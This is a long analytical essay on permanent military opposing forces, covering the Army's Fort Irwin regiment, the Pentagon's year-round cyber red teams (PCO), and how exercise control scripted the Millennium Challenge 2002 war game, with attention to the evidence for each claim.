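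The take-home packages did not solve this problem. Only about a third of commanders rated them better than "somewhat useful", and one received his package three months after the exercise. 22 per cent said they had been able to keep their companies up to strength and work on their weaknesses after returning home.

A 1998 review by the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that units at the National Training Center had been making many of the same mistakes since 1994, such as failing to coordinate artillery with advancing troops. This suggests that the Army was not correcting the causes, although individual soldiers may still have learned from their visits, since each visit involved different people.

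Reconnaissance is the clearest example. In about 50 battles that trainers recorded for Goldsmith and Hodges, visiting units found the enemy's positions and obstacles only about half the time. The researchers recommended changes to manuals, courses and equipment. In *Running Blind in the Desert*, a later study of units' take-home packages, Sanderson notes that two earlier studies had identified reconnaissance as a major weakness, and recommends further changes to doctrine. Another Army monograph, *Heavy Brigade Offensive*, reports that ten years of improvements had not significantly raised brigades' success rate. In 1999, Rosenberger still called reconnaissance their most serious organisational flaw, and blamed a lack of scouts and equipment. The resident enemy had repeatedly exposed the weakness, but if Rosenberger was right, brigades could not have fixed it through practice alone, because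 only the Army's leadership could provide the missing scouts.

Nobody can say how much the centres improved the Army overall. GAO complained in *Army Training* (1986) that the Army had not worked out what data it needed or how to measure performance, and 13 years later GAO found much the same. The centres cost about $1 billion a year, but the Army had no standard measures of whether they worked and had declined to fund a data-collection plan that would have cost about $2 million.

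Researchers had limited success in filling this gap. The Army Research Institute kept a team at Fort Irwin from 1986 until budget cuts closed it in 1995. According to Cady, the team never produced a lasting system for measuring unit performance objectively, partly because the location and laser data were unreliable. RAND used questionnaires in which the centre's trainers scored units from 0 to 5. From these scores, Hallmark and Crowley found in 1997 that companies that planned well, for instance by issuing orders on time, tended to do better in battle. However, the scores depend on each trainer's judgement, and they compare units with one another rather than with how the same units would have performed without the training.

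### How the centres restrained the enemy

Before the centre opened, Army researchers Warnick and Smith (1981) expected pressure to "water down" its opposing force so that American units could make a good showing, and they urged its managers to resist. Their report, *Battlefield Realism*, examined two exercises with well-trained opposing forces. In one, the opposing force frequently beat a Marine unit whose own officers had judged it well trained.

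GAO found that by 1999 all three centres were routinely limiting their opposing forces. Exercise control capped the enemy's use of chemical weapons, mines and artillery, and the enemy commander needed permission to exceed the artillery limit. At night, enemy scouts could use artillery to destroy only a set number of vehicles, so that the visiting unit would have enough left to begin its mission in the morning.

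The limits on the opposing force had a sensible purpose. Nearly half of the commanders in GAO's survey said that their battalions had arrived only somewhat or marginally ready for battalion-level tasks, and a unit that loses most of its vehicles overnight cannot practise the next day's attack. But the limits also concealed weaknesses. One Army official told GAO that many commanders went home with an unrealistically high opinion of their units. A battalion that survives because the enemy has used up its quota of kills has learned little about its ability to hide. If exercise controllers make the training easier for good reasons, the report to the unit should explain what would probably have happened without the limits.

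Adverse findings could also disappear after the exercise. In the following 90 days, 54 of the 96 battalions reported the same or a higher level of readiness to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet 95 per cent had lost significant numbers of key people in that time, and 76 per cent of commanders said they had not been able to work on all the weaknesses the exercise had revealed. The formal readiness reports reflected neither problem.

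### Keeping the enemy up to date

A permanent adversary can become very good at imitating an enemy that no longer matters. In 1999, eight years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Army's training centres in California and Germany still mostly used a Soviet model from the 1970s. Fort Irwin, the California centre, did less than those in Germany and Louisiana to include city fighting, terrorism and civilians on the battlefield. The manuals and drills that preserved the regiment's skill probably made this worse, because every new soldier learned to fight as part of a motorised rifle company. The Louisiana centre did better, partly because the Army had set it up for light and special operations forces, which already had to deal with such conditions.

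Boredom is a related risk. Warnick and Smith found that playing the enemy became monotonous and damaged morale, and they suggested alternating between two opposing forces. The regiment has at least changed roles over the years. It has played Krasnovians and the militia of a "Bilasuvar Liberation Front", and it now plays Donovians.

The regiment's methods have changed more in recent years. Cady wrote in 2018 that units at the centre practised jamming far less than they would in combat, because it interfered with civilian radio. In 2026, Breaking Defense reported that the regiment used equipment ranging from backpack jammers to copies of high-powered Russian systems. The regiment cannot completely shut down visiting units' communications, but it can force those units onto slower backups. Commanders who are used to digital maps then struggle to coordinate and send their units forward a few at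 a time.

The regiment also tunes in to the video from visitors' drones. Inexperienced operators leave their own coordinates on the screen, which lets the regiment launch a simulated strike on them. It uses generative AI to produce false orders and, with training on recordings of visiting commanders' speeches, to imitate their voices. Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander, said his soldiers had tested these methods successfully.

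Black and four fellow officers wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2025 that the regiment has only about 40 per cent of an armoured brigade's combat power and had long relied on simple, flexible plans. Adding drones, sensors and jammers made those plans harder to coordinate. After six months of debate in the autumn and winter of 2024–25, the regiment combined its scouts, drones and anti-tank units into a new formation called Centaur Squadron.

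Centaur operates ahead of the main force. Its vehicles cover the first three to five kilometres, and its drones watch and attack across the next five to ten. When the visitors push forward, the vehicles withdraw, but the drone and jamming teams keep fighting from behind the defending infantry. The officers say that this leaves a visiting brigade too scattered to concentrate its larger force. They are describing their own unit's success and give no figures, but the reorganisation shows a benefit of permanence, because the people who saw the problem in battle after battle could redesign the unit and test it on the next visitors.

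The centre has also drawn on the war in Ukraine. The Modern War Institute's *Preparing Your Unit to Win the First Fight of the Next War* lists precision strikes and the contest over public opinion among the features the centre now includes in its exercises.

The Army has recently begun using the regiment to try out equipment as well as to train people. *Black Jack Soldiers, Operational Evaluation Command drive Learning at Speed* (Yano, 2026) describes a visit by an armoured brigade with 39 new or modernised systems. The brigade had three days to experiment with limited attacks before the main battles began. When high winds grounded its drones, its losses rose. Analysts sent senior leaders daily reports during the exercise, whereas operational testers had traditionally delivered their results months later. Yano works for the command that did the analysis, and the scores he describes are soldiers'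 ratings of the equipment from 0 to 100. These ratings can show which systems soldiers find hard to use, but not whether the brigade fought better with them.

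## The Pentagon's year-round cyber opposing force

The US Defense Department has teams of hackers who attack its own working networks throughout the year, whereas the Army's resident opposing force stays in the desert and brigades come to it. Before these attacks began in about 2014, red teams usually had a week or two on the same networks during an exercise. The change makes it possible, with some care, to compare short and long attacks on the same targets.

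Most of the evidence comes from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees trials of new weapons and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. In fiscal 2003 Congress also told the office to examine every year how well the combatant commands protect their information. These headquarters each direct American forces in one region, such as the Pacific, or for one purpose, such as transport.

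### A week or two, and little disruption

The test office does many of its cyber assessments during the commands' large training exercises. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021, these exercises last one to two weeks, which leaves a red team little time for stealth. Real attackers can be more patient. The hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in late 2020, kept access to commercial networks for months.

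Commands also restricted what red teams could do once they were inside. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mullen, ordered every combatant command to test its most important missions under realistic cyber attack within three years. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016, exercise planners then made room for red teams, but the commands severely limited the teams' actions because they did not see cyber attack as something to train for.

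In fiscal 2014, exercise controllers usually let red teams enter a network and copy information, but seldom let them use it or block a service. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for that year called these limits understandable because people were using the networks for real work, but warned that the limits could give staff a false sense of security.

Two-week attacks were still long enough to expose familiar weaknesses. Red teams imitating beginner and intermediate hackers got in mainly through weak web services and deceptive emails, then spread using stolen passwords. Overall compliance with security standards exceeded 85 per cent, but a single weak password could be enough to let an attacker in. Short attacks were less suited to finding flaws that take weeks of quiet searching.

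### How the year-round attacks work

In 2013 the test office and Pacific Command agreed that one test a year was not enough. They planned a series of smaller events leading up to a major exercise, with a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force (PCO) playing a hostile state. The test office later renamed the force Persistent Cyber Operations, still abbreviated PCO.

PCO depends on ground rules that stay in force from one exercise to the next. Leaders at Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved them in fiscal 2014, and Northern Command agreed to take part from fiscal 2015. The rules allow attacks all year, so a team can start looking for a way in without waiting for an exercise.

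PCO organised existing, certified military red teams for longer missions rather than creating a new unit of attackers. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office ran the operation, and the Air Force's 177th Information Aggressor Squadron later helped.

A mission begins with slow reconnaissance to find a weak access point. Once inside, the team tries to move to other machines and take control of more powerful accounts, such as an administrator's. Red teams often do this with stolen passwords and software already on the network. In 2016 few defenders had tools that could spot such an intruder. The password was valid and the software was approved, so the only clue was unusual behaviour.

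By the time an exercise starts, the persistent team may have several footholds in the network. It hands them to the exercise's red team, which can then attack from the inside, as a well-prepared enemy would.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 describes a mission of this kind that lasted about six months, at least a dozen times as long as a typical exercise. It supported linked exercises at Indo-Pacific Command (formerly Pacific Command) and Transportation Command. Three red teams worked in several regions and used real intelligence to choose specific targets. However, each team had to stay within designated parts of the networks and pursue objectives that the commands had set, so the commands kept some control over what the teams could find.

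### What the persistent teams found

DOT&E made its strongest claim for PCO in 2016, when it wrote that the persistent teams had found serious vulnerabilities missed in "more than a decade of short-duration, less realistic exercise events" and that the commands had quickly dealt with them. In its *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2019, DOT&E similarly wrote that the teams had found critical flaws that nobody had detected before.

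The most specific public example dates from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Defense Department hurriedly set up a system called Commercial Virtual Remote so that staff could work from home. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2020, the persistent teams found configuration mistakes in the system that would have let an attacker into the commands' unclassified networks. They told Cyber Command, and the department's chief information officer issued instructions for fixing the mistakes.

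This episode is better evidence for permanence than the broader claim of 2016. The pandemic had largely stopped travel, and the test office's cyber tests and assessments fell from 114 in fiscal 2019 to 69 in fiscal 2020. The persistent teams still had their busiest year so far, because they already had permission to attack and could work remotely. A team that still had to negotiate access might well have started too late to catch a flaw in a system already in use.

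PCO spread quickly at first and then levelled off. By fiscal 2019 the test office was paying for it at six commands, and it was still paying for six in 2020 and 2021. The Missile Defense Agency and the agency that runs the department's global network approved PCO work on their networks at the end of fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2023 the test office expanded the operation to three certified red teams, which supported seven commands. The office planned eventually to offer every command a mission each year.

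In 2021 DOT&E admitted that PCO was "more 'part-time' than persistent" because it had too few planners and operators. A year later DOT&E reorganised PCO around selected military missions instead of regions, since an attack on one mission might cross the boundaries of several commands.

The attacks appear cheap compared with the exercises they support. In 2020 DOT&E put the cost of a cyber assessment at $400,000 to $800,000, and that of a large exercise at $8 million to $18 million. The assessment figure covers planning, analysis, red teams and often help from the persistent teams, so it is not the cost of keeping a persistent team for a year. The comparison also does not show that a long attack is better value than a short one, since both cost little compared with moving thousands of troops.

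### Long access is not the same as permanence

The 2016 claim is plausible, but it is weaker evidence for permanent adversary units than it first appears, because the test office created PCO, paid for it and then judged the results. In the same chapter, the office recommended that commands use PCO routinely, so it had a reason to present the results favourably. It has also criticised its own red teams as understaffed and poorly equipped, which suggests some candour, although such complaints also support requests for money.

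Outsiders cannot check the details because the full results are classified. The 2016 public statement does not give the number of flaws or explain what made them serious. A dozen flaws that each exposed a command's war plans would matter more than a hundred outdated programs on office computers.

The order of the tests is also a problem. The persistent teams came after the short exercises, so anything they found was something the earlier teams had missed. Another round of short exercises might have found new flaws too. Networks also change, and a team in 2008 could not have found a flaw that an administrator introduced in 2015. A fairer test would have a short-exercise team and a persistent team attack the same network at the same time and compare what each found.

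The test office described the earlier exercises as less realistic as well as shorter, and its public statement does not separate the effect of realism from that of length.

Above all, both sides of the comparison involve standing teams, not ad hoc ones. The military's certified red teams were standing units before PCO existed, and they also attacked in the short exercises. PCO gave teams of this kind more time and a lasting permission to attack. If the 2016 claim is right, even a permanent red team misses serious flaws when it has only two weeks on the network, but this does not show that outside consultants with six months of access would have done worse.

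Permanence may still make long access practical. A command has to trust people who will spend half a year inside its networks, and agreeing on one set of rules with a known unit is easier than negotiating with a new team each time. The persistent teams could also keep their footholds and pass them on. These are good reasons to think a standing team would do better than a temporary one, but the test office did not measure either effect.

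### Find, fix, verify

A red team can report the same weakness every year without anyone repairing it. By 2014 the test office had been reporting some network flaws for years, and it decided to get involved in the repairs. It called the resulting cycle "find-fix-verify".

After an attack, the assessment team tells the network's owners exactly how it found and used each weakness. Specialists, whom the test office calls a "Green Team", help the owners repair each flaw or limit the damage it could do. Testers later return to check that the same attack no longer works. By 2020 the programme had held 65 events devoted to repairs.

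The last step matters most because it prevents a command from closing a finding just by promising a fix. The cyber teams have also shortened the wait for repairs. In fiscal 2025 they held joint events where attackers showed defenders what they were doing and system owners repaired flaws almost immediately.

There is some evidence that the cycle works. DOT&E wrote in 2023 that commands "almost always" defended their networks and missions better in later assessments. In 2020, it reported that commands that regularly trained under cyber attack kept their missions going with fewer losses. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reports that at two or more commands, red teams could not break into the headquarters network, or could not move around it after someone had given them access.

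These results cover all the office's cyber assessments, so they do not show that persistent attacks improved commands more than short ones did. Some improvement was also likely without the red teams, because the department was installing security updates faster and tightening access to its data during these years.

The attackers may have become weaker too. In fiscal 2025 the test office reported that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, and that they needed more resources. Either better defences or a loss of skilled attackers would cause this difficulty, so a higher score for the defenders shows progress only if the red teams are at least as good as before.

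Outer network defences improved, but internal defences did not always improve with them. In 2023, most of the commands and services the test office assessed had effective outer defences, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded. The office reported year after year that critical missions remained at risk from a capable enemy.

### What year-round access did not change

Standing ground rules gave the attackers time, but commanders still rarely let them do serious damage. In 2021 DOT&E reported that exercise controllers seldom let troops experience the effects of a realistic cyber attack, because those effects might disrupt other training. The same complaint appeared in 2022, eight years after commands first approved the rules.

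The restriction exists because a command that has spent $10 million on rehearsing troop movements cannot rehearse them if its network fails on the first morning. A real network may also support operations elsewhere, or systems on which people's safety depends. But the restriction also hides the most important weakness, because exercises cannot test whether a command's staff can carry on without communications that nobody may switch off. DOT&E acknowledged in 2022 that it had only limited data on whether forces could keep working under an advanced attack.

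The test office has found partial ways round this. Attackers can do more harm on a cyber range, a closed copy of a network that nobody depends on. During exercises, specialists work out what a cyber attack would have done to the military mission and pass their assessment to exercise control, which can add the effect to the scenario. The value of this form of adjudication depends on exercise control accepting unwelcome answers. Some commands, led by Indo-Pacific Command, had made their exercises more realistic by 2023. In fiscal 2025 commands were still cautious, but they allowed controlled attacks with minor effects.

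### Skilled attackers leave for industry

A permanent unit can lose its institutional knowledge if its best people keep resigning. In 2016 DOT&E wrote that the department had an "enviable share" of expert red team operators seven years earlier. Many had since moved to private companies, often for higher pay and a more relaxed workplace, while demand for red teams had more than doubled. Those who stayed were so busy that they had less time to train, and they fell behind the attackers they were supposed to imitate.

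By fiscal 2019, according to DOT&E, several certified red teams had lost so much skill that the test office could no longer use them effectively, and they risked losing their certification. Most of the remaining teams could imitate an enemy of at most moderate ability. None could routinely match the most advanced states, although the persistent teams had been set up to imitate them.

The pandemic made it harder to keep people because companies began to offer high salaries and remote work. In 2023 DOT&E reported that red teams had lost many experienced operators over several years, and it expected the recovery to take many more years. The office tried to fill the gaps with experts from universities, national laboratories and industry, and with software that automates routine tasks.

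The Army's regiment in the Mojave copes with heavy turnover by drilling and examining newcomers. Red teams may find this hard to copy because their targets and methods change quickly and private companies compete for the people they train. They also had too little time for training. Even a formally permanent team will lose its knowledge unless it can afford to keep some of its experts and has time to teach newcomers.

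### The cuts of 2025

The persistent teams also depended on an office that a defence secretary could shrink at short notice. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. Military Times (2026) reports that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and argued that the changes would make the forces more effective.

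At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the planned reductions at about 74 per cent of staff and almost 80 per cent of the budget.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more weapons programmes, sometimes in areas they did not know well. They feared that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults. A halt to one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing.

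That review covered weapons, so it does not show how the cuts affected attacks on networks. The cyber work may have suffered less than the rest. Military Times reports that the office created a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of its other teams. Congress had required the annual cyber assessments since 2003, which may have protected them from an order aimed partly at work without a legal basis. Congress had also taken an interest in the persistent teams, and DOT&E sent it a report on PCO in January 2024.

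The teams were still working in fiscal 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists six PCO campaigns, five at combatant commands and one in the Air Force. Red teams used access they had gained at some commands to attack targets in other parts of the world. The office planned similar campaigns for fiscal 2026. But fiscal 2025 ended four months after Hegseth's order, so the total includes work from before the cuts and is weak evidence of the cuts' lasting effect.

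The red teams belong to the armed services, which gives them some protection from job cuts at the test office. The office pays for and coordinates their missions, but its cuts did not abolish the teams. An Army budget line also supports a red team that carries out PCO for combatant commands, according to a summary by HigherGov, a company that tracks government spending. If that money continues, the Army could keep some of the attackers at work even if the test office is weaker. But the commands would still need someone independent to check that they had fixed what the attackers found.

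## Millennium Challenge 2002: how a war game was scripted

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million American war game. Its organisers said beforehand that the enemy could win, and on the fourth day the enemy commander crippled the American fleet. The exercise's controllers restored most of the ships, and two days after the attack they began directing the enemy's forces themselves. Military commands also restrict the red teams that attack their networks, but the controllers of this exercise went further by deciding how the war would end.

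The game ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered it, and the organiser was Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that studied how the services should fight together. About 13,500 people took part, some with real ships, aircraft and vehicles at nine sites and others at 17 simulation sites. According to the command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether an American task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade.

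The phrase meant winning in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. Under a doctrine called effects-based operations, Blue, the American side, would combine force with diplomacy, economic pressure and propaganda to change the enemy's behaviour. Blue's staff guided these efforts with an intelligence system called operational net assessment, which pooled data about the enemy and was supposed to predict its reaction to each move. In the scenario, set in 2007, the enemy was a rogue general who held the south of a Gulf country and four disputed islands.

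On 18 July, General William Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters, "This is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here." Fabius Maximus' blog post *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces the Army Times story that quotes him.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. Kernan later said he picked Van Riper because he was a good fighter and a controversial one. Van Riper had reason to be wary. According to Micah Zenko in War on the Rocks, exercise control told him in a smaller game the year before that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were.

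Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report dated 12 August, three days before the game ended. He had a grievance, so his account needs checking against the organisers'. But he recorded dates and exercise control's stated reasons, and quoted some of its messages. He also graded most restrictions by how much they would distort the conclusions.

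### Limits on Red's opening moves

When play began, Blue's carrier group, its amphibious ships and advance parties from the Army and Air Force were already in the Gulf. Red had planned to attack them on the way in, by laying mines and firing missiles from unidentified merchant ships during the 17 days between the last preparatory event and the opening day. Exercise control refused to allow this because Blue's staff could not revise their orders during that time.

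Red also planned to confuse Blue about whether the general was acting for his national government. Exercise control did not allow this for the first two days because the American officials who would have handled the diplomacy had regular jobs and could not work on the game full-time.

At nine every night, the game entered a twelve-hour shift that exercise control called "non-experimental." Red could not begin any significant attack during this shift because there were too few people to run Blue's side of the simulation around the clock. Exercise control rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. The last version let both sides move, but only Blue could start a fight on land.

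Jones's 2024 Washington Post article, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, describes this rule more broadly than Van Riper's report does. Jones writes that after the fleet's defeat, Red could not initiate combat while the Americans could. Van Riper's report applies that wording only to the night shift, which had restricted Red since the first day.

Computers also limited what Red could do. The models that simulated ballistic missiles were connected to real military systems, so Red could launch only in fixed windows and had to give notice. On 27 and 28 July, Red asked to have terrorists shoot down a chartered airliner and a tanker aircraft on their way to the war. Exercise control rejected both requests. It explained that the airliner was part of Blue's deployment schedule, which was running on a computer with little memory to spare, so nobody could stop or change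 the run.

The two sides also had different rules for equipment. Red had to document every capability it wanted, whereas Blue received weapons that did not yet exist. Blue's ships fired 117 missiles at Red's ballistic missiles. Van Riper calculated that the Navy would have owned at most 50 suitable missiles, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence.

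### The strike on the fleet

Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. Van Riper had tried twice to open talks, without success. He concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so he attacked first.

He knew that Blue could intercept phone calls and radio traffic, so Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier, and its control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. The next day Red struck the fleet with missiles launched from the air, land and sea.

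A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience in surface warships then assessed the recorded hits ship by ship. He had commanded a group that trained sailors in damage control and firefighting. He counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. Exercise control ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, and listed as fully operational several ships that he had judged to be out of action.

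Van Riper quotes exercise control's basis for the figure as the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Exercise control worked out how many ships the rest of the game required and set the losses accordingly, without claiming to have a better estimate of the damage. That is a reasonable way to plan the following week of an exercise, but it has nothing to do with how many ships the missiles would have sunk.

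Popular accounts are wrong about the strike in several respects. Jones writes that 19 ships were "destroyed and sunk", and other accounts say 16. The expert's table separates ships that were destroyed from ships that were out of action, so neither figure should be treated as a count of ships sunk. General Peter Pace, defending the decision to continue the exercise, spoke of Blue being killed on the first day, but the attack came on the fourth. Many retellings feature swarms of speedboats loaded with explosives, but Van Riper wrote that his small boats, fishing fleet, pirates and mini-submarines had "minimal effects".

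### Did the computers sink the ships?

A fault in the simulation helped Red. The organisers had linked 42 computer models that different services had built for their own purposes. After the strike, technicians found that some of Blue's defensive missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The expert redid his assessment without any of the air-launched hits, which favoured Blue because working defences would probably have missed a few missiles. The revised assessment spared one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

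Kernan described two larger faults at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, which GlobalSecurity.org transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast to keep clear of commercial traffic. The simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet suddenly appeared close to Red's shore, whereas the Navy would have kept it over the horizon. Operators had also switched off the model of the ships' self-defence systems because it kept shooting at civilian aircraft and vessels.

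The expert's correction for air-launched missiles addresses neither problem. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post by a naval enthusiast, treats the two problems as the likely cause of the disaster and says Van Riper had no basis for claiming victory. But the blogger admits that there are at least three conflicting accounts, with no good way to choose between them, and that the official report does not blame these problems for the losses.

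The fight near the coast was at least partly deliberate. The Navy ran its own experiment alongside the game, and in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report*, Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003) list coastal cruise missiles, mines and submarines among the threats that the experiment posed on purpose, in a difficult environment close to shore. They also warn that play would be realistic only if people coordinated the various simulations closely, and nobody did this for the ships' positions.

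The strike is poor evidence of how many ships a real enemy would sink. It is much better evidence about Blue's intelligence, because the failure to foresee the attack does not depend on how many ships Red sank. A 15 July assessment had reported that Red's aircraft were practising for missiles to arrive almost simultaneously on a valuable American ship, yet Blue's staff did not expect the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, could see both sides' plans and wondered why the staff were missing it. Blue's commander did sense what was coming, but from conversations with other commanders. Operational net assessment was supposed to provide the warning, and Cash told reporters that "obviously, it failed".

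### Exercise control takes over Red

The ruling on the ships and the scripting were separate decisions, although popular accounts often treat them as one. Van Riper still commanded Red for two days after the strike. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff instead. The director explained that Blue had "not set conditions" for its landings, and that Red's simulated forces had to match the live troops' timetable.

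The messages Van Riper quotes show how this worked. Exercise control listed Red's surviving air defences one by one and recorded which had their radars on. A radar gives away its position when it transmits, so Blue could find and bomb those that were on. Red was to "absorb expected BLUE strikes" for 13 hours. If enough of the defences survived to threaten Blue's aircraft, exercise control would turn them off in the computer over the following two hours. A second message that day concerned "aligning numbers" of troops on the objectives to give Blue suitable odds.

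On the same day, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not fit the general's character. Van Riper objected that the organisers themselves had described the character as willing to use chemical weapons in exactly that case. When Red asked again on 1 August, exercise control refused for a different reason, saying Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the game. Two days later, Blue's senior adviser took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

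By 5 August Blue was planning to take the four islands but could not assemble enough troops to attack all of them with good odds. Exercise control had Red script a surrender on two. Van Riper saw three possible explanations for the shortage: the designers had made Red too strong, Blue's intelligence had not directed its attacks well enough, or the models had left Red with troops it should already have lost. Each would have been worth knowing about, but the surrender made it harder to tell which applied.

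Blue was also hunting the rogue general. Red had placed him in the simulation from 1 August, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August, exercise control scripted his location each day. Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August, as the script required.

Van Riper told Jones that he stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser, and he signed his report as Red's senior mentor two weeks after the director had bypassed him. Some accounts wrongly say that he stormed out.

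### The organisers' case

Kernan's best argument for barring a chemical attack was stronger than either reason Van Riper had heard at the time. The game had large transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the military needed them for real operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Red had contaminated the landing area with a persistent chemical, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else. Blue could do neither, because the aircraft would be gone and there were few other training areas in the United States where it could land. "So we basically said he can't do it right now," Kernan told reporters.

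Joint Forces Command also wanted to watch Blue's staff plan the later phases, which included an airborne assault, an amphibious landing, a short-notice raid and the transition after the fighting. A Blue force without ships could have practised very little of this. General Pace asked whether it was better to sit idle for 13 days or to come back to life and get 13 more days of experiment.

Some questions do not require an enemy that can choose its own moves. Kernan admitted that he had forced Blue into a risky raid, but he wanted to know how fast Blue's commander could gather intelligence, decide and pass on orders, not whether the raid would succeed. A scripted enemy is adequate for that purpose and may be preferable, because researchers can give two staffs the same problem.

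Van Riper's isolation made the conflict worse. He had cut himself off from information about Blue to avoid an unfair advantage, so, according to Kernan, he did not know about many of the deadlines. The refusals must have looked arbitrary to him. By September, Kernan regretted having used the phrase "free play".

Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who ran the game, told Army Times that August that exercise control had left Van Riper free in some parts of the game and constrained him in others so that the experiment and the live exercises could go ahead. His account is accurate as far as it goes, but it does not explain how anyone could use results from the constrained parts to test a war-winning concept.

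Cash also defended the exercise more generally by comparing it with the Army's National Training Center, which he had once commanded. He said that even there the opposing force's commander could think freely but not act freely, because his job was to create suitable conditions for training visiting units. By that standard, exercise control had done nothing unusual, but the center exists to train brigades, whereas Joint Forces Command had set out to assess a theory of war.

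### Restarting the game and claiming a result

It is not dishonest for an exercise director to revive simulated casualties, as the trainers at Fort Irwin do. Several thousand people had travelled to take part in Millennium Challenge, and sending them home on the fourth day would have taught them little.

However, the first result must still count after the restart. Suppose Blue loses its fleet, gets it back and then captures the islands. This shows that Blue can capture the islands if it still has a fleet, but it doesn't change what the first attack showed about whether the fleet would survive. The officers rehearsing Midway could likewise have played on after Ugaki overruled the umpires, provided they still worried about the losses.

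Joint Forces Command did not distinguish between the two. Its spokesman, Captain John Carman, said that the game had properly validated all the major concepts. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) says that a similar claim by the deputy commander drove Van Riper to go public. Anderson had been on the red team. SIGNAL, a trade magazine, also reported that the experiment had "tested and validated" new ways of fighting.

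Kernan was more careful by September. He said that only two of the four main concepts were going forward for approval, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment were not ready. This counts in the organisers' favour, because Red's attack had called those two ideas into question. He still expected effects-based operations to become American doctrine, though. He also denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand: "We did not preconceive anything."

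The command's final report is hard to reconcile with that denial. It calls the game the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", but also concedes that exercise control eventually limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. A reader who saw only the first statement would assume that Blue had beaten an enemy who was trying to win.

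At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander cited a planned special forces raid on a terrorist group as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the raid's intelligence had come directly from exercise control, and somebody later "reversed-engineered" the plan to connect it to the database. In September, Cash told reporters that operational net assessment had persuaded Blue's commander to go after a few individuals instead of launching a large conventional attack. If he meant this raid or the one that killed the rogue general, he was crediting the system with information that exercise control had supplied.

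The Air Force general who led the game's air and space forces told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Exercise control had ordered the enemy side to reveal some of those defences and was prepared to switch off the rest. The stealth aircraft may have done well without this help, but anyone using the result to argue for buying more of them should first check whether they did.

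### Grading each restriction by its effect

Van Riper's most useful idea was to grade each restriction by how much it would affect an assessment of the concepts, from minimal to very significant. Complaints about a rigged game usually treat every restriction as equally bad.

| When | What exercise control did | Effect on the assessment, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Barred attacks on forces travelling to the Gulf | Moderate |
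| First two days | Stopped Red from hiding the general's ties to his government | Significant |
| From the start | Barred Red from opening attacks at night | Significant |
| 27–28 July | Refused attacks on an airliner and a tanker | Moderate to significant |
| 28–29 July | Changed the night rules twice | Minimal |
| From 29 July | Bypassed Red's commander and scripted events | Very significant |
| 29 July–3 August | Barred chemical weapons and took control of their location | Significant |
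| 5 August | Scripted a surrender on two islands | Moderate alone |
| 5–9 August | Scripted the Red general's location | Very significant |

He gave no such grade for the reduced ship losses, but he wrote that an assessment based on the models' results would differ from one based on exercise control's rulings. He called these evaluations subjective, and they come from one man who had lost his command to the people he was judging. He was less harsh about other problems, dismissing the confusion over the night rules as a distraction for his staff and calling the game's one-sided television news a minor problem.

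Some of his evidence was weaker than he could have known. He thought Blue had conducted almost no propaganda or other information operations, and he rated this a significant obstacle to the assessment. After play ended, exercise control told him that Blue had carried out many such operations, but nobody had passed the material to Red. This still hindered the assessment, although Blue was not at fault.

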